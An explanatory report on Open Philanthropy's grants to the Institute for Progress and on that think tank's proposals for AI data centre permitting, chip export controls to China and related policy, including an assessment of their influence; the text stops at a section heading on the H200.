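# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Institute for Progress and the think tank's work on AI, chips and skilled immigration

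## The think tank, its funder and what was paid

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on science, technology and immigration policy. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched it in January 2022 with early money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets nearly all its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It has published two awards to IFP, from October 2021 and March 2023, totaling $11,556,660.

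Neither award is specifically for AI work, but the larger one let IFP choose its own subjects. Over the following years, IFP wrote at length about how to build AI data centres in the United States, whether American companies should sell AI chips to China, and how to admit more foreign scientists and engineers. Some later government actions look like what IFP had asked for. Whether the grants deserve any credit or blame for that depends first on how much Open Philanthropy paid and for what.

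In this report, "compute" means the processing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, processors built for that job, which companies install in very large numbers in data centres. "General support" means a grant that the recipient may spend on any of its work, so nobody can trace the money to a particular paper or meeting. A project grant, by contrast, is tied to a named task.

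### IFP and Open Philanthropy

Stapp and Watney had both directed policy work at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, and had earlier been fellows at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Progress is a policy choice* (2022), they gave their new organisation the mission of speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future".

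The Institute for Progress' *Team* page lists five policy areas: metascience (how governments fund and organise research), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, and emerging technology, which includes most of the AI work. Within these areas, IFP looks for issues that are important, tractable and neglected. The same three tests are common in effective altruism, a movement for evidence-led giving that has close ties to Open Philanthropy.

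IFP also prefers issues that get little publicity. In a 2022 interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, Watney endorsed the "Secret Congress" theory that the measures most likely to pass are often the ones cable news ignores. He wanted a middle course between working unseen and running a loud campaign. This is a sensible way to get things done in Washington, but the results are hard to study because quiet influence leaves little in the public record.

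The link between funder and grantee grew closer in 2026. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced on July 9 that Watney had left IFP to oversee its US AI policy work, government relations and Abundance and Growth Fund, which now covers innovation policy. Stapp remained IFP's chief executive, and Tim Fist, who had directed its emerging technology work, became president.

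### The two awards

Open Philanthropy made its first award to IFP in October 2021, before the think tank opened. Its *Institute for Progress* page now lists the grant as $2,215,000 over one and a half years for "research and advocacy" on policies relevant to several of the funder's areas, such as immigration and scientific research. The sum was smaller at first. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* entry, which describes IFP's funding as of July 2022, put the grant at $1.6 million, and Open Philanthropy updated its figure that September. The *Institute for Progress* page of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $2,115,000 in the amount field but $2,215,000 in the text below it.

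The second award, made in March 2023, is for general support. Good Ventures listed it as one grant of $7,800,000 over three years, but Open Philanthropy later described it as three grants totalling $9,341,660 over the same period. Good Ventures described IFP as working on high-skilled immigration, metascience and biosecurity. The later description, which Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress* page reproduces in full, replaces biosecurity with "biotechnology, and other emerging technologies", the closest either award comes to mentioning AI.

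Open Philanthropy filed both awards under innovation policy. It has a separate programme for risks from advanced AI, and neither award belongs to it.

The second award's three years ended around March 2026, and no renewal or award for AI work has been found. Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's list of grants, counts two "other" grants to IFP on its page for the 2023 award. One is presumably the 2021 award. The second may be the 2023 award counted again, or a further grant. When Coefficient Giving announced Watney's appointment in July 2026, it called itself an early supporter of IFP and mentioned no new funding.

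### What the tax returns add

American nonprofits report their income, spending and assets each year in a public return, Form 990. IFP files as a 501(c)(3) charity, so donations to it are tax-deductible and it may lobby only within limits. Its sister organisation, IFP Action, is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby more freely but whose donors get no deduction. Neither organisation's return lists Open Philanthropy's instalments individually, so what follows is partly inference.

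The revision of the 2023 award raised the listed amount from $7,800,000 to $9,341,660. The increase of $1,541,660 equals IFP Action's entire income for 2023, according to the *Ifp Action* page on Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances. An exact match is very unlikely to be chance. Open Philanthropy probably listed only the grant to the charity at first, then added two more that went to IFP Action. If so, about a sixth of the "general support" went to IFP Action, which can lobby more freely than the charity. IFP Action had no employees in 2023 and spent only $212,136 that year, of which $120,000 was a grant to another group, the Humanity Forward Foundation.

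Cause IQ also lists a $500,000 grant, labeled "Immigration Reform", from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund to IFP Action. InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups and their backers, describes the fund as Open Philanthropy's political arm. Cause IQ logged the grant on January 2, 2024, before most tax returns for 2023 had come in, which suggests it was paid in 2022. If so, it is in addition to the $11.6 million. Otherwise, it could be one of the three grants in the revised total.

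IFP's own accounts also fit the $7.8 million figure. According to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit returns, IFP was owed $5,212,051 at the start of 2024 and $2,600,000 at the end. If the $7.8 million came in three yearly payments of $2.6 million starting in 2023, IFP would have been owed $5.2 million and then $2.6 million on those dates, almost exactly what it reported.

The same arithmetic explains a puzzle in the accounts.

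| Year | IFP's income | IFP's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $970,000 | about $1.2 million |
| 2023 | $8,198,072 | $3,079,238 |
| 2024 | $1,075,917 | $3,597,698 |

The figures for 2023 come from Cause IQ's *Institute for Progress* page and the others from Siviq (those for 2022 by subtraction). IFP's reported income fell by more than half in 2024 while the think tank kept growing, which seems to be an effect of accrual accounting. Under this method, a charity that receives a firm promise of money over several years records the whole amount as income in the year of the promise, and later instalments don't count as income. IFP seems to have recorded all $7.8 million in 2023, including the second payment, which arrived in 2024. It showed a deficit of $2.5 million in 2024, a little less than one instalment.

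If that reading is right, the pledge made up 84% of the income IFP recorded over the two years. A single payment of $2.6 million equals about 72% of what IFP spent in 2024, but Open Philanthropy did not necessarily fund that share of the year's work, since IFP could carry money over from one year to the next. Without Open Philanthropy's money, IFP would have been a much smaller organisation. At the end of 2024 IFP held about $880,000 in cash and securities, roughly three months' spending, and was waiting for the last $2.6 million.

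The returns don't show how much of this went to AI. IFP divided its 2024 spending into programmes ($2,868,554), management ($538,935) and fundraising ($190,209), and by type of cost, such as salaries, rent and travel. It was not required to divide it by policy area, and did not. The list of best-paid staff is only weak evidence, because it leaves out junior staff and outside consultants, and the founders worked across several areas. IFP's immigration counsel, Amy Nice, earned $283,598 with benefits, more than either founder. Jeremy Neufeld, its senior immigration fellow, earned $155,621, and Fist, the only person on the list with a technology title, earned $147,720.

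### The funder's reasons and the other donors

Two years after the second award, Open Philanthropy gave its fullest account of why it backed IFP. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) argued that new ideas drive long-run growth in living standards and that regulation and sluggish institutions hold them back. The fund was to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, other donors matched it, and the fund took over the existing work on housing and innovation policy. Berger and Reid put innovation grants since 2021 at more than $20 million. IFP's two awards come to about half of that.

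In March 2025 they called Open Philanthropy one of IFP's founding donors. As proof of success they cited a 2023 partnership in which IFP worked with the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American basic research, to test new ways of paying for high-risk projects. They did not mention AI, although IFP had by then published several papers on AI data centres. The earliest AI work listed on the Institute for Progress' *Tim Fist* page dates from June 2024, fifteen months after the second award, so Open Philanthropy cannot have chosen IFP because of those papers.

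By July 2026 the emphasis had shifted. Coefficient Giving praised IFP's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" across its areas of work. Counterfactual impact is the difference an organisation made compared with what would have happened without it. Coefficient Giving also noted that Watney had managed the work on AI as well as on metascience and immigration. The announcement gives no examples of this impact, and a funder is unlikely to voice doubts when introducing a new executive.

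Besides Open Philanthropy, IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as backers. Cause IQ lists a Sloan grant of $248,730 for bringing federal agencies together with researchers who study science itself. Early money also came from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at the Mercatus Center, and from Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe.

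IFP also received money linked to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The EA Forum entry records $480,000 from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, and further support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder. Cause IQ lists $300,000 from Building A Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. These entries may overlap, so they cannot safely be added together. In 2024 IFP also recorded a $150,000 "loss on refund of contributions". Its tax return does not identify the donor who was refunded, and a connection with FTX would be a guess.

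### The objection about donor influence

One couple's fortune pays for a large share of the people who advise Washington on AI. Critics have objected to this since at least October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and also funded think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

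Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on speculative catastrophes would distract lawmakers from the harms of existing systems, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would entrench the largest AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest because they let the AI industry place staff in Congress who might write the rules for it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that money was the motive and said that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz, an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic, pledged to put any returns from that stake back into philanthropy.

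None of them mentioned IFP, and neither did the article or *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), which covered similar ground for Semafor that month. The omission was reasonable because IFP had yet to publish its papers on compute, and its grants were small compared with the $97 million that Open Philanthropy had given the Georgetown centre. Raji's complaint would also not fit IFP well, since much of IFP's later AI work was about building faster.

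The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, criticized IFP by name in a November 2024 article in The American Prospect about the "abundance" movement, a loose coalition that wants to make it easier to build housing, energy and technology. The article accused the movement of wanting deregulation and often deferring to large technology companies. It described IFP as having "a bevy of corporate ties" and listed its backers as Open Philanthropy, Patrick Collison, Schmidt Futures (the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt), Emergent Ventures and, formerly, Bankman-Fried. The article offers little evidence about IFP and AI, since it gives no figure for Open Philanthropy's grants and discusses none of IFP's AI proposals.

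The group returned to the subject in 2026, when its researcher Dylan Gyauch-Lewis reported in The American Prospect on a leaked fundraising document that credited Moskovitz with $40 million a year for abundance causes. Zack Rosen, who helped write it, told the magazine that the document's overall total was an estimate and well above the grants being made. The article does not mention IFP. The political right has criticized effective altruism on different grounds. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for spreading AI "doom".

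IFP responds to worries about its donors by saying that it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments and that the "vast majority" of its support is unrestricted. Its 2024 return lists $2.7 million of its net assets as restricted by donors, but that is probably the last $2.6 million instalment, which accountants treat as restricted until it falls due. Unrestricted funding matters here because a donor who gives general support has not commissioned a paper on chip exports. Nothing in the public record suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for one.

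The answer leaves the main concern unresolved. A fortune from Facebook can give its owner a say in technology policy even if it reaches a think tank through a foundation and not as a corporate donation. An organisation that depends on one donor for most of its budget also has reason to keep that donor happy, whatever the terms of the grant.

The two organisations also overlap in personnel. IFP's team page listed Matt Clancy as a non-resident senior fellow and gave Open Philanthropy as his employer. Coefficient Giving confirms that Clancy worked at IFP before joining the grantmaker, where he led the innovation policy programme and now leads the Abundance and Growth Fund. The grant pages do not list the officer who decided on either award, so it is unclear whether he was involved. Watney has overseen the fund since July 2026. If IFP sought a renewal there, two of its former colleagues would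 be in charge of the programme considering it. Such arrangements are common in small policy fields and need not involve any impropriety, but they mean the funder's praise of IFP is not an independent assessment.

### Three questions about influence

IFP describes itself as "laser-focused on counterfactual policy impact", so that is a fair standard to judge it by. The three questions below apply to its proposal for Special Compute Zones for data centres, its paper on selling Nvidia's Hopper chips to China and its visa proposals.

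1. Did policy follow the proposal? The government's action has to come after IFP's paper and resemble it in details that IFP did not simply share with everyone else in the debate.
2. Is there a record of contact or citation? That could be a footnote in a government document, testimony, a meeting that an official confirms, or a former IFP fellow in the office that wrote the rule. IFP's taste for quiet issues means that a missing record proves rather little.
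3. Would it have happened anyway? AI companies, other think tanks and officials with ideas of their own were often pushing the same way, and some of them had far more money than IFP.

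## Building AI data centres in the United States

IFP's most developed work on AI concerns data centres and the electricity they need. IFP began its series *Compute in America* in June 2024 with the goals of building AI infrastructure in the United States, developing new sources of energy for it, and protecting the resulting AI models from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how companies build a data centre. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, a study of future power needs in October 2024 and a policy playbook in February 2025.

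The playbook's main proposal was that the federal government help AI companies get power and permits quickly, and that the companies in return guard their models against foreign spies. President Biden issued an order that included both measures shortly before the playbook came out. President Trump kept the effort to speed up power and permits but dropped nearly all of the security requirements.

### Why power is scarce

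In their October 2024 study for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta noted that the computation used to train the largest AI models had grown about fivefold each year. They calculated that training for longer and using chips more efficiently could together sustain only about 18 months of that growth, after which developers would need bigger clusters of chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters of 2030 to need around a million chips and 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

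The study also estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need 130 GW more by 2030, while forecasters expected American generating capacity to grow by only 30 GW. This compares global demand with one country's supply. The study puts the growth in AI demand at 60% to 330% of the growth in American capacity, but 130 GW is about 430% of 30 GW. It also assumes that shipments of AI chips start from 4.8 million in 2023 and rise 50% a year, which would give about 82 million in 2030, not the 40 million it states.

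The general direction is less doubtful. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reached a similar view in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which calls electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

AI companies also want "firm" power, which is available day and night whatever the weather. In 2024 an Nvidia H100 chip and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year over a four-year life, and the electricity to run it cost about $550, so leaving a chip idle wastes far more money than it saves on electricity.

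In *Compute in America*, Datta (2025) told the audience that "we just don't have enough energy build-out" and that permitting was one of several causes. The playbook lists others, including that the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030 and that investors were wary of new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plant. Datta concentrated on permits because he thought nobody had a good solution for them. IFP's diagnosis is sometimes reduced to the claim that the country has enough energy and that permits and lawsuits stand in the way, which is how the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, sums up the talk.

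In his account, agencies expect opponents to sue, so they lengthen their reviews until they think the paperwork will survive in court. Investors then can't tell when a project will be finished, so they demand a higher return or invest elsewhere.

His example was Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a high-voltage line between Iowa and Wisconsin. Its developers entered the regulatory process in 2014, got their first approvals from local governments and three federal agencies in 2019 and 2020, and finished building in 2024. Conservation groups fought the route through a wildlife refuge. In March 2024 a federal judge in Wisconsin halted work on a crucial segment, but an appeals court later overturned the injunction, as Power Technology reported. The final ruling for the agencies came in September 2025, after the line was complete. According to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies' Cardinal-Hickory Creek Transmission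 Line Review Upheld* (2025), Judge William Conley was nevertheless "sympathetic" to the complaint that the utilities and agencies had found a loophole.

The delay also harmed the environment. Datta said the line eventually connected nearly 200 emissions-free energy projects. A supporter of the line complained that existing wind farms had to limit their output while they waited for it, according to Fresh Energy's *Clean energy organizations celebrate the state court approval of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek*.

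The case only partly supports Datta. About half of the ten years had passed before the first approvals, so the lawsuits themselves can explain at most the other half. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the rest, but that is hard to measure. In Heatmap's *Permitting on Federal Land Has Long Been a Headache*, Elizabeth McCarthy of the Breakthrough Institute discusses a wider review of cases from 2013 to 2022, which found many energy projects tied up in environmental litigation. But Cardinal-Hickory is a transmission line, and Fist and Datta wanted AI companies to build power plants on site to avoid waiting for transmission lines. The shortage of turbines may delay a gas plant beside a data centre more than lawsuits would.

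### The bargain in Special Compute Zones

In the playbook, the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW, about 50 times the size of the largest then running. The president would appoint an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies and lead the search for sites. Suitable sites included federal land, retiring coal plants, and areas with nuclear plants or good geothermal prospects. Training clusters can go wherever there is power, while data centres that answer users' requests work better near their customers.

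Agencies would then speed up permits in the zones and help finance power plants. In return, companies would have to meet security standards such as the Pentagon's strictest cybersecurity rules for its contractors. Intelligence agencies would help them test their defences, screen staff and track shipments of chips. Fist and Datta conceded that existing standards would not stop the most capable attackers, and wanted the government to develop better ones.

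They justified this exchange by pointing to a market failure. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but a thief who copies it can run it fairly cheaply. The developer bears only part of the loss. The public bears the rest if, say, a hostile state uses the model for cyberattacks, so companies have too little reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. All of them might be better off if they all did it, but none wants to go first. If the government makes security a condition for getting power faster, a company that pays for security gets something valuable in return.

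One weakness of this plan is that it binds only companies that want federal help. The October study describes how xAI brought a data centre online in Tennessee with around 14 gas turbines on site. A company that can do that has little need for a zone, so it doesn't have to promise anything. The government also loses its leverage if it gives fast permits to every large data centre, whether or not the owner has agreed to better security.

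### The legal tools

Putting the zones on federal land would trigger the same environmental reviews that IFP wanted to shorten. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before approving them, and building on federal land or with federal money generally counts as such an action.

Its main remedy was the categorical exclusion, which lets an agency decide in advance that a type of action normally does little environmental harm and needs only a brief check. Federal agencies used such exclusions for over 99.5% of highway projects in fiscal year 2022. Laws such as the Clean Water Act still apply to an excluded project. IFP wanted new exclusions for early steps like design, test drilling and ordering parts.

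The Energy Department can't pay out a loan for a new type of nuclear reactor until the environmental review is complete, and the developer may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before then. If early work were excluded from the review, the department could lend in stages and share the risk. Another of its loan programmes, Section 1706, finances the conversion of old energy sites. Owners planned to retire 74 coal plants, with 35 GW of capacity, by the end of 2029. Those sites are already connected to the grid, so a company could build a cleaner plant there without waiting for a new line.

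The most aggressive tool was the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence. Title I would let the government move data centres to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers. This would not increase the supply of turbines in the short run, so other customers, including utilities that serve households, would wait longer. Title III allows loans and purchase agreements "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta suggested that this might let agencies waive NEPA reviews and override state and local restrictions, including zoning, though they acknowledged that it would break with current practice. They also recommended keeping some reviews secret on national security grounds, which would make it harder for opponents to sue.

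### What Biden and Trump adopted

Biden signed his order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025. In it he told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites for leading AI data centres, if possible, and set a goal of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025. Companies that leased the sites would have to protect their models to federal standards, let the government's AI Safety Institute test the models for national security risks, and disclose who their investors were.

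That is close to IFP's bargain, but the playbook was not yet out. The White House also had its own process under way. Its *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) traces the White House data centre task force to a meeting with large computing companies in September 2024, a month before Fist and Datta published their study of power needs.

The playbook treated Biden's order as a start, but faulted it for lacking a full plan for permits or turbine shortages, requiring clean power, and setting security rules that were too weak. The complaint about clean power was slightly overstated, since Biden's definition of clean energy allowed gas plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

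In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025) answered the Trump White House's public request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, with the zones as its leading recommendation. IFP and three other groups, two of them conservative think tanks, also published *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a collection edited by Yu, Ruiz and colleagues (2025). In the chapter *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist urged Trump to issue a new order correcting Biden's.

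Trump issued an executive order on July 23, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also addresses data centre permitting.

| | IFP's playbook | Biden's order | Trump's order and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Federal land, coal sites, nuclear and geothermal areas; clusters of at least 5 GW | Federal land | Federal land, military bases and contaminated sites; projects above 100 megawatts can qualify |
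| Environmental review | New exclusions, emergency rules and security exemptions | One broad review, dedicated staff and existing exclusions | New exclusions; federal aid below half of a project's cost presumed not to trigger review |
| Power | All sources, mostly gas at first | New clean power | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable" sources |
| Money | Federal loans and purchase agreements | Companies pay | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
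| Security duties for AI companies | Strict, in exchange for help | Federal standards, model testing and checks on investors | None in the order; the plan bars foreign adversaries' technology |

Trump corrected much of what IFP had disliked about Biden's approach to permits and power, but he revoked Biden's order in full, including the security rules that IFP had called too weak. The Action Plan's closest replacement for those rules is a proposal for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. This may have been partly influenced by IFP's submission, which had asked for better standards and a pilot secure data centre. But the proposal is for military and intelligence agencies' data centres, and leaves the companies that develop AI models free to decide how to protect them.

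The resemblance on speed is weak evidence of influence. Trump's order leaves out the proposal's most distinctive parts: the zones, the czar, the Defense Production Act and the exchange of speed for security. Others were also proposing much of the rest. PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for 'Digital Enterprise Zones' May Supercharge US AI Development* covers OpenAI's reported call in 2024 for special economic districts for AI, and Anthropic published its own report on federal land, permits and transmission. Both companies had a direct financial interest and easy access to officials. The provision on federal aid is the most likely to be linked to IFP, because it addresses the loan delays that Fist and Datta had described, though by a different legal route.

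No official is known to have credited IFP with any part of either order. But presidential orders rarely cite think tanks, and IFP's submission, like others, allowed the government to reuse its text without attribution. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan in the White House, later discussed it in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview in IFP's publication Statecraft. The two sides evidently knew each other, but a later interview can't establish who shaped the plan.

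### Objections and events in 2026

Local opposition has become the largest political obstacle to data centres. *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll from the end of August in which 51% of Americans thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good. Trump told critics that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so the security conditions look unlikely to return.

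Groetzinger (2026) reports in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on public land in June 2026. The bureau amended an existing right-of-way, without a new environmental review or public comment period. Groetzinger, who writes for a conservation group, warns that this shortcut could hurt the industry. If opponents win in court, developers will face the same uncertainty that Datta wanted to remove.

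IFP has little to offer people who don't want a data centre nearby. It favoured federal land partly because "local control is limited" there. It also proposed nothing like Biden's requirement that companies plan to keep their projects from raising other customers' electricity bills. Earthjustice's *Lawsuit Challenges FERC Approval of Central U.S. Grid Operator's Fast-Track Energy Plan* covers a scheme to connect new power plants sooner, justified by demand from data centres. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objects that the scheme lets developers pass large upgrade costs on to households and jump ahead of clean energy projects. Three-quarters of the capacity requested was gas. IFP preferred on-site power, which would avoid some of these costs, but its October study noted legal claims that one such arrangement, Amazon's at a nuclear plant, would raise other customers' bills.

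On climate, IFP argues that gas is needed at first and that demand from AI companies will pay for geothermal and nuclear plants later. This depends on companies making the switch. Fist and Datta note that a gas plant takes about 20 years to pay off while chips last about four, and they expect cheaper alternatives to leave some gas plants stranded. That would cost investors money but help the climate. However, a plant that has already been paid for may keep running as long as its fuel is cheap.

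Fist and Datta favour public loans for some of the world's richest companies, even though electricity is about 5% of the companies' costs. They agree that the companies can afford to invest, but argue that nobody wants to bear the unpredictable costs of the first few plants of a new type, and that the public would get better security for its money. The second argument does not apply to Trump's order, under which the public would provide the money without getting better security in return.

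People who think AI is already advancing too fast have a more basic objection, which is that the zones could speed it up further. IFP responds that someone will build the clusters anyway, and that the American government can better oversee and protect them at home. This holds if the zones would only move clusters from the Gulf to Nevada. But IFP also argues that power is a bottleneck, and removing a bottleneck should increase the total amount of computing as well as move it. The playbook doesn't weigh that drawback. With strong security, the zones might still have been worthwhile to someone worried about AI risk, but they look much worse without it.

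### The Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress answered such worries more fully in August 2025 with *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects. It published 15 of them on August 11 and has added two since. Ten are meant to speed up science, for example with automated laboratories or a large database for finding new antibiotics. The other seven are about security.

Here too, IFP argues that companies build what they can sell, so some of AI's benefits may arrive late and some of its dangers may get too little attention. Its editors criticize AI safety researchers for relying on top-down controls, such as licences for large models, and for neglecting how to respond once dangerous abilities have spread widely. The editors want to use AI to build technology that helps defenders more than attackers.

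One of the projects, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, addresses the part of the zones bargain that Trump left out. Security Level 5 is the top of a scale from the research organisation RAND and is meant to withstand the most capable states. IFP's March submission describes some of the gaps. Nvidia's latest chips can keep data encrypted during processing across a rack of servers, but not yet reliably across a whole cluster. An attacker with physical access can open the hardware or pick up secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. IFP proposed the pilot data centre and a government prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that don't slow the chips much.

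The project doesn't quite fit the collection, because it aims to keep models out of the wrong hands, an approach the editors think others rely on too much. *The Great Refactor* fits their argument better. It would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source software so that attackers can't exploit errors in how programs handle memory. Everyone who runs the software would be safer, even if attackers had equally good models.

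In January 2026 IFP turned the collection into an open call. It offers authors $10,000 for a published proposal and promises to help them develop a plan, meet philanthropic funders and find someone to lead the project. It does not promise to pay for the work, and its page lists no funder or finished result for any of the 17 projects.

Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, has publicly thanked IFP for coordinating "AI Moonshot proposals" to help guide his American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make science ten times faster by 2030. This is the clearest public link between an elected official and IFP's AI work. Officials from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also made supportive statements, but neither agency committed any money.

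## Selling AI chips abroad

IFP's work on data centres was about giving the United States more compute, but from 2025 the think tank also argued for giving China less. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, the Institute for Progress (2025) warned on December 7 that unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip could almost erase the American lead in new AI computing power. President Trump announced the next day that he would allow sales. A year later few H200s had reached China, mainly because the Chinese government had kept them out.

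### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need an export licence. Since October 2022, it has required one to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Its main measure, total processing performance, is the number of calculations a chip can do per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so its score is about 15,800. Chips with a lot of processing power for their size need a licence if they score above 1,600.

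The threshold matters because Nvidia can design chips to stay within it. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, calculates slowly but moves data in and out of memory quickly. Training a model depends mostly on calculation speed, while running one depends mostly on memory speed. As a result, the H20 outperforms the H100 at running models, although it looks far weaker by the official measure.

Nvidia made about a million H20 chips in 2024. IFP published *The H20 Problem*, a paper on how to stop the sale of 1.3 million AI chips to China, on April 15, 2025, according to its *Emerging Technology* page. The administration blocked the H20 that month by writing directly to Nvidia, a quick method that ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* explains. The paper came too late to have caused the ban. Tim Fist was already calling the new control overdue in an interview the next day, which TBPN Digest's *Institute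 for Progress researcher* (2025) summarizes. If IFP influenced the decision, it did so through earlier conversations.

By August the administration was letting Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, and the company planned to give the US government 15% of its revenue from chip sales there in return, as Semafor's *Debatable* noted. In September Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

### IFP's estimate for the H200

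The H200 is the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. In November 2025 Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, and the H200 was the next candidate. Supporters of the sale stressed that it was a generation behind. IFP replied that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so performance per dollar mattered more than the power of a single chip. It estimated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster for training models, and from the same amount to five times as much for running them.

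Nvidia advertised a thirtyfold advantage for Blackwell over Hopper in running models. IFP divided this by 2 because developers were not yet fully using Blackwell's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, by 3.5 because buyers could in principle link Hoppers together better than Nvidia had assumed, and by 2.5 because Hoppers were cheaper. That left a 1.7-fold advantage. The division by 3.5 is the least certain, since Nvidia no longer seems to sell the system that links Hoppers this way and Chinese engineers would have to recreate it. Without that system, industry experts told IFP, H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much for typical large models.

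IFP then compared how much new AI compute the two countries would gain in 2026 under nine scenarios. It measured compute in B300s, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, and took most of its inputs from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, which it had published in October 2025.

In the mildest scenario, American companies produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s. Roughly three-quarters go to buyers in the United States and the rest to buyers in partner countries. China's own factories produce the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, and smugglers bring 4% of American output into China.

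Legal sales would add to the chips China gets by other means. China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, so IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend enough to buy 26% of Nvidia's planned output, or 1.13 million B300s. The H200 gives only 70% as much training performance per dollar as the B300, so the same money would buy about 2 million H200s, equivalent to 790,000 B300s.

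| New compute in 2026 (millions of B300s) | No sales or smuggling | Smuggling only | Smuggling and H200 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| China: own production | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| China: smuggled chips | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| China: H200s | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| American lead | 21x | 10x | 3.9x |

IFP's own figure for the American lead in the mildest case is 4.0x. In the most extreme case, China buys far more, chipmakers can't expand production, and every chip for China means fewer for other customers, so the lead falls to about 1.3x. The lead grows in every case if American developers learn to use Blackwell's 4-bit calculations at scale, which Hopper chips can't do. It would then be 49x without sales or smuggling, and between 2.1x and 6.7x with unlimited H200 sales.

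The result depends most on how many chips China buys and how few it can make itself. IFP put Chinese production at 1–2% of the American total in 2026, so even modest imports greatly change the ratio. IFP's headline comparison also overstates the effect of legal sales, because it compares a scenario with no smuggling to one with both smuggling and legal sales, and smuggling alone would cut the American lead by about half.

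The estimate also covers only one year's new chips, and the gap is narrower for all the chips in use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a lead of about three to one in number, and the American chips were also better.

### What happened to the H200

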